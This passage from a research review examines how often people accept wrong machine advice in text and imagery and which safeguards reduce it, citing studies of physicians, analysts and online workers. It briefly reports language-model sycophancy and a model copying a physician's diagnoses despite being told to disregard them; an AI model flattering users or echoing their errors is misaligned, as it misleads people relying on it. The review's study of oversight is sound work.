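On the same measure, people accepted wrong machine advice at similar rates in text and imagery. In the CSIRO text study, people given explanations accepted about 60 percent of wrong answers. In the imagery study, members of the public accepted about 66 percent of wrong advice about aircraft. The raw aircraft figure is lower, at 18 percent, because it counts only people who switched to the wrong advice and leaves out everyone who was wrong to begin with.

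A fairer comparison subtracts the errors people make without machine help, which excludes the CSIRO experiment. The table uses the radar results from See and colleagues, the estimates for the public and cadets from Kahn and colleagues, Bono's trial with security analysts, and the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues.

| What people judged | Errors with a false output | Errors without it | Difference in points |
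|---|---|---|---|
| Radar image, open ground | 0% | 5% | −5 |
| Radar image, scattered trees | 49% | 37% | 12 |
| Radar image, line of trees | 39% | 20% | 19 |
| Aircraft picture, cadets | about 31% | about 23% | 8 |
| Aircraft picture, public | about 66% | about 48% | 18 |
| Email, false alarm | 54% | 48% | 6 |
| Written claim, wrong explanation | 65% | 51% | 14 |
| Email, false all-clear | 46% | 17% | 29 |

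The differences range from −5 to 19 points for images and from 6 to 29 points for text. Most of the two ranges overlap, and the differences vary more within each medium than they appear to between the two. These experiments do not support a general claim that false text misleads people more than false image cues do.

Text and images may mislead people in much the same way. The acceptance rates calculated for CSIRO imply a d′ of about 2.0 for people with the full article, 1.9 for people with passages and 1.8 for people with an explanation. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that people with explanations could tell true answers from false ones almost as well as the others. They were just much more willing to say yes, like the Israeli analysts with the 80 percent aid.

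The argument for worrying more about text than about cues in imagery is stronger for omissions, because it follows from the form of the output and does not depend on comparing error rates.

### What error rate and difficulty could explain

The experiments varied in how often the machine was wrong. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, the CSIRO answers 30 percent of the time, and the phishing agent's all-clears 5 percent of the time. Participants who expect half the answers to be wrong have good reason to check more often than those who expect one in twenty to be wrong.

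A difference in reliability alone can produce a gap as large as those between the studies. When the aid's stated reliability rose from 33 to 80 percent, it went from lowering the Israeli analysts' false alarms by 5 points to raising them by nearly 10, with the same people and the same kind of image. If language models are right more often than the image programs of the 1990s, people would probably follow the models' errors more often even if text were not especially persuasive.

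The difficulty of the task matters just as much. In the radar experiment, false boxes appeared to help slightly on open ground but to cause a loss of 19 points beside the trees, though differences between the sets of images may explain some of that change.

Difficulty could also explain some of the gap between the cadets and the public. Suppose everyone believed that the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Under the earlier formula for disagreements between a person and a model, someone who is right 52 percent of the time should give a contradicting AI a 73 percent chance of being right and switch, while someone who is right 77 percent of the time should give it a 47 percent chance and keep their answer. The cadets could therefore have switched less just because they were better at the task, even if their attitude to machines was the same as the public's. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for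 practice scores, but five pictures measure ability only roughly, so the adjustment probably did not remove the whole effect.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The image and text experiments differ in both the type of evidence and the form of the machine's output. Both are usually visual in the image experiments and written in the text experiments. An experimenter could separate the two factors by showing participants an image with a machine-written sentence about it, or a report with a passage marked by the machine.

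Suppose each analyst has to find missile launchers at a series of bases. For some bases the evidence is a radar image, and for others it is a set of written reports. The machine's output takes one of three forms, each used with both kinds of evidence:

- a mark, which is a box on the image or a highlighted passage in a report
- a sentence, such as "There is a launcher beside the northern treeline"
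- the same sentence with reasons, such as the length of the vehicle

The experimenter would test the material on other analysts without the machine, then choose images and reports that were equally difficult and took equally long to check. The machine would be wrong equally often on both, and participants would get the same information about its reliability. Some outputs would leave out a launcher, to measure omission errors. A control group would judge the same bases without the machine.

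Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between wrong-acceptance rates of 30 and 40 percent, it would need about 350 wrong outputs in each condition. If the machine is wrong 30 percent of the time, that requires roughly 1,200 judgments per condition, or about 7,000 across all six conditions. At a 5 percent error rate, the total rises to about 42,000, or 210 analysts judging 200 bases each. The real number would be higher, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. An experimenter could start with the 30 percent error rate and then repeat the most important comparison at 5 percent.

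If a false sentence about a radar image misled more analysts than a false box on the same image, the cause would be the wording. If the sentence misled more analysts only when it included reasons, the cause would be the argument. If sentences and boxes had the same effect on images, but false outputs of every kind misled more people when the evidence was written, the cause would be the difficulty of comparing a claim with documents. If there were no difference once checking took equally long, text would be more dangerous only when its sources took longer to check.

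## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce acceptance of wrong text?

To get analysts to accept fewer false statements, an agency can change their training, the order in which they work, or what the tool shows them. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly on doctors and online workers. Many of the tests measured overall accuracy and did not separately measure how people responded when the model was wrong. A low wrong-acceptance rate can also mislead, because a safeguard may lower it by making people reject more of everything, including true statements.

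### Telling caution from better judgment

Suppose a tool gives analysts 1,000 statements, of which 100 are wrong. In the invented figures below, two safeguards each cut acceptance of wrong statements from 60 to 35 percent. The last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell true statements from false ones.

| Safeguard | True statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | True statements rejected (of 900) | Wrong statements accepted (of 100) | d′ |
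|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 45 | 60 | 1.39 |
| General caution | 84% | 35% | 144 | 35 | 1.38 |
| Better checking | 95% | 35% | 45 | 35 | 2.03 |

Analysts who become more cautious without getting better at telling true from false catch 25 more wrong statements than before, but they also reject 99 more true ones. Analysts who check better catch the same 25 without rejecting any more true statements.

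General caution can still be worthwhile if false statements do enough damage. Let w be the share of statements that are wrong, a₀ and a₁ the shares of true statements that people accept before and after the safeguard, and b₀ and b₁ the same shares for wrong statements. The number of extra true statements rejected for each extra wrong one caught is

(1 − w)(a₀ − a₁) / [w(b₀ − b₁)]

In the example, caution is worthwhile if accepting a false statement is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a true one. If only 1 percent of the statements were wrong and people behaved the same way, it would have to be more than about 44 times as harmful. The same caution therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve.

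A safeguard can reduce acceptance of wrong advice just by making people follow less advice overall, so researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice based on more than one type of data. People using one interface rejected more of the wrong advice than people using another (43.8 percent compared with 35.4), but they also followed less of the correct advice (67.8 percent compared with 77.4). These rates imply that people were, if anything, slightly worse at telling good advice from bad with the first interface (d′ of about 0.31) than with the second (about 0.38). The study concludes that its interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they judged it.

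The same check applies to replacing explanations with source passages, which was associated at CSIRO with lower acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

### Training

Training should help if it teaches people where models tend to fail, so they know what to check. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

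Physicians with the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for physicians with the unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points, and it was 14.0 points on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the gap in top diagnoses there was about twice as large, roughly 29 to 37 points. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

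Because the trial had no group that worked unaided, this gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. A bigger problem is that everyone had taken the course, so the trial gives no estimate of how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or just as badly. The trial is still good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make professionals immune to wrong advice.

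Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, compared two lessons on writing prompts. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots did two tasks before the lesson and two after it. In each task, they ranked items by their value for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. For the lesson, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy, then 28 people learned general rules for writing prompts and 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

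The special lesson did not significantly improve people's final rankings or reduce how often the model's advice included items that the user had wrongly chosen. It did reduce the odds of the model putting a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. This reduction may be partly a statistical accident, because the model had agreed with this group unusually closely on a related measure before the lesson, and unusual results tend to move back towards the average.

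The experiment had 60 participants, and its control group also learned about sycophancy, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, neither study shows that training reduces acceptance of wrong text. Kamali and colleagues found that training helped intelligence analysts, but with AI-generated images rather than text.

### Answering before the model does

An analyst who writes down a judgment before reading the model's can compare the two, which should weaken anchoring. An analyst who has already written "probably an exercise" will at least notice the disagreement if the model has written "likely to attack".

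Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), varied whether 70 US physicians saw a customised version of GPT-4's analysis of each case before or after giving their own. Twenty-seven saw it first. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system, read its response and could then revise. In both groups, the system could also compare the physician's reasoning with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

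Physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis scored 75 percent at first and 82 percent after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent, but the 3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

This comparison is not a good test of whether answering first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the model, which averaged 87 percent on its own, outperformed the physicians. When the model is usually right, anything that makes people defer less, as answering first may, will tend to lower their scores, even if it also helps them catch the model's mistakes.

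The physicians who answered first still considered the model's input afterwards. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues do not report how many of the 12 involved a model error, which would be more useful here.

Answering first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631. The difference was not significant, but when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Adding a minute and a half to a ten-minute case is probably practical for an important assessment, but less so for someone handling a hundred routine reports a day.

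A model that sees a person's judgment before giving its own may copy it. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it had not seen them and 48 percent of the time when it had, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. Similarly, Koyuturk and colleagues found that people who started the survival tasks with more wrong items got advice containing more wrong items. An analyst who shows the model a draft before asking for its opinion may therefore get the same mistake back in slightly different words and take it for confirmation. The obvious remedy is for analysts to write down their judgment where the model cannot read it.

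The better evidence for this safeguard comes from the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a misleading negative summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews and rated the product. But these people had both read the evidence and committed to a rating, and either could have protected them. The result may therefore not apply to an analyst who commits to a guess before reading any of the forty reports about the brigade.

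*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which measures that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance, but users rated these measures worse. Analysts may therefore skip them if they can.

Another way to slow people down is to show them arguments against the model's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated the odds of two possible answers before and after consulting a language model. Those who also saw model-written arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, although this result came from an exploratory analysis. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, the same safeguard removed much of the benefit of correct explanations. Adversarial questioning, the most effective measure in the dissertation on military cyber-intelligence, is a similar safeguard, though the participants in that study may not have been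 people.

### Making corrections easy

People may accept a wrong statement because rejecting it means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, in an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each worker checked tables from company reports to judge whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models make. Half of the workers could reject a suggestion with a click, while the others also had to type in the correct figure.

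Workers who had to type the correct figure accepted more wrong suggestions, as the researchers expected, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

Making correction easier therefore mostly made workers more cautious about all suggestions, right or wrong. The researchers scored each worker on seven suggestions, four wrong and three right. For accuracy to stay level or rise when correction was harder, acceptance of right suggestions must have increased by at least a third more, in percentage points, than acceptance of wrong ones. In a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, one-click rejection with these effects would cause analysts to reject many more true statements than false ones.

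That doesn't justify a heavy correction procedure. In this experiment, rejecting a true statement counted as a mistake that no later check could correct, whereas when an analyst flags a true sentence, it takes only the time someone needs to check it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags. An intelligence office could do the same by letting an analyst mark a doubtful sentence with a click and sending it to a colleague. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so its effect on errors is unknown.

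Whether workers caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. Assuming each worker saw one error of each kind, they accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions overall. A similar gap would be worrying in intelligence work, where a wrong date is usually easier to find than a misunderstanding of what a fuel delivery means.

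A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference to overreliance, though *Is That Clear?* cites earlier research in which making checks more worthwhile did reduce it. Starting with three wrong suggestions rather than three correct ones also made no difference.

Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, which Beck and colleagues regard as one of their most important findings. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 57 percent and accepting them all 43 percent. This favoured the sceptics, who could easily have done worse than the others with a tool that is nearly always right.

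### Marking uncertainty

If a tool could mark the statements most likely to be wrong, analysts could spend their time on those. Suppose ten of 100 statements are wrong and the analyst has time to check twenty. If the tool marks twenty statements, including seven of the wrong ones, the analyst can catch seven. Checking twenty at random would catch two on average. Marking statements this way improves people's ability to tell true from false, which general caution does not, provided the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

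The three wrong statements left unmarked are the weak point, because readers may treat the absence of a mark as an all-clear, and false all-clears misled security analysts in Bono's trial. A planted claim is especially likely to go unmarked, because a model that finds the same story in four articles is unlikely to show uncertainty about what they say.

Most of the work aimed at intelligence analysts is still at the design stage. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) presents and evaluates eight visual ways to mark uncertainty in model-written summaries, and describes four prototypes of a system in which three software agents help an analyst validate language-model output. These designs are meant to help people trust a summary to the right degree, but the project's stated contributions do not include measuring how often readers accept a false sentence.

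*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, explores how retrieval-augmented tools could separately show the reliability of the documents they fetched and the model's confidence in its own synthesis. This design idea is sensible, because a model can be rightly confident that an article reports an exercise even when the article was planted, but it is not a result about analysts' behaviour.

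In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory planned to interview analysts about their reactions to several model outputs with uncertainty information. Interviews could reveal that analysts misread a symbol or find it distracting, but not whether it changes what they accept. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a system built on the thesis's design principles to monitor posts on X about world events, and reports that it handled adversarial content poorly.

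The tests of behaviour come from fields other than intelligence analysis. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's reliance on a model's answers. That could again be general caution, with people trusting right and wrong answers alike less. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, highlighting parts of the text did not significantly change how often people followed wrong suggestions, and written reasoning made them follow wrong suggestions more often. Experienced tutors followed fewer wrong suggestions than online workers did in most conditions.

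### Withholding the model's view, or letting it decide

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports the largest behavioural test of displayed uncertainty and also examines when to hide it. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true.

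About 1,500 people took part in an initial experiment. The researchers used the results to design five ways of dividing the work, then tested all five on another 2,000 people. The table also shows what would happen if the AI decided everything. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person looked at.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
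|---|---|---|---|
| People | No assessment | 68.9% | 48 |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No assessment | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI | – | 73.3% | 0 |

When people made all the decisions, withholding the AI's assessment lowered accuracy by more than three points. Showing the AI's probability as one of only three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure, which is useful for designing marks for a summary. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, withholding its assessment of the rest made no detectable difference. Its assessments of those cases were close to guesses, so they gave people little useful information.

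The best-performing policy let the AI decide whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33 percent or above 69 percent. People would have judged these statements more accurately by following the AI. For example, when the three-level display showed an 81 percent probability, people judged 78 percent of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. In the initial experiment, 29 percent of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

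Letting the AI decide alone raises the wrong-acceptance rate, because nobody can reject its mistakes. Total errors still fall, because people can no longer overrule it when it is right. This makes the policy a good choice for an agency that wants the fewest errors on routine questions. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

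As with the phishing agent's all-clears, having no person check the cases where the AI is confident is a worse trade-off when someone is trying to deceive the model. An adversary would target those cases, whereas nobody chose the Wikipedia statements to fool GPT-4o.

### What practitioners propose

Two essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, approach the problem from the analyst's side. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems that reward speed and easily readable products make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson calls for analysts to make "posture choice" explicit, which presumably means stating their stance on a question before the pressure for speed determines it.

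Having analysts answer first is probably the closest tested measure, since it also makes them do something deliberate before they read the machine's version. The time it takes is a real objection in the setting Edmondson describes, because an office that rewards speed will find it hard to keep up a procedure that adds a minute or more to every case.

Edmondson also says that these pressures rarely show up as immediate error. The MIT experiment partly supports this. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, yet the researchers estimate that the lost effort made only a modest difference to accuracy. If the damage builds up over months, as analysts lose the habit of forming their own view, an hour-long experiment will miss most of it. A good score in such an experiment would then be weak evidence that a safeguard works in an office.

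*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so relies on an agency to observe and interpret them. If using a model is further delegation, the agency has to decide which work to hand over, and the MIT experiment shows how it could use data to do so. It would need a record of how often the model had been right on similar questions. It could build this record for summaries by having people check a sample against the sources, but would struggle to do the same for judgments about whether a foreign government intends to attack, because there are few such cases.
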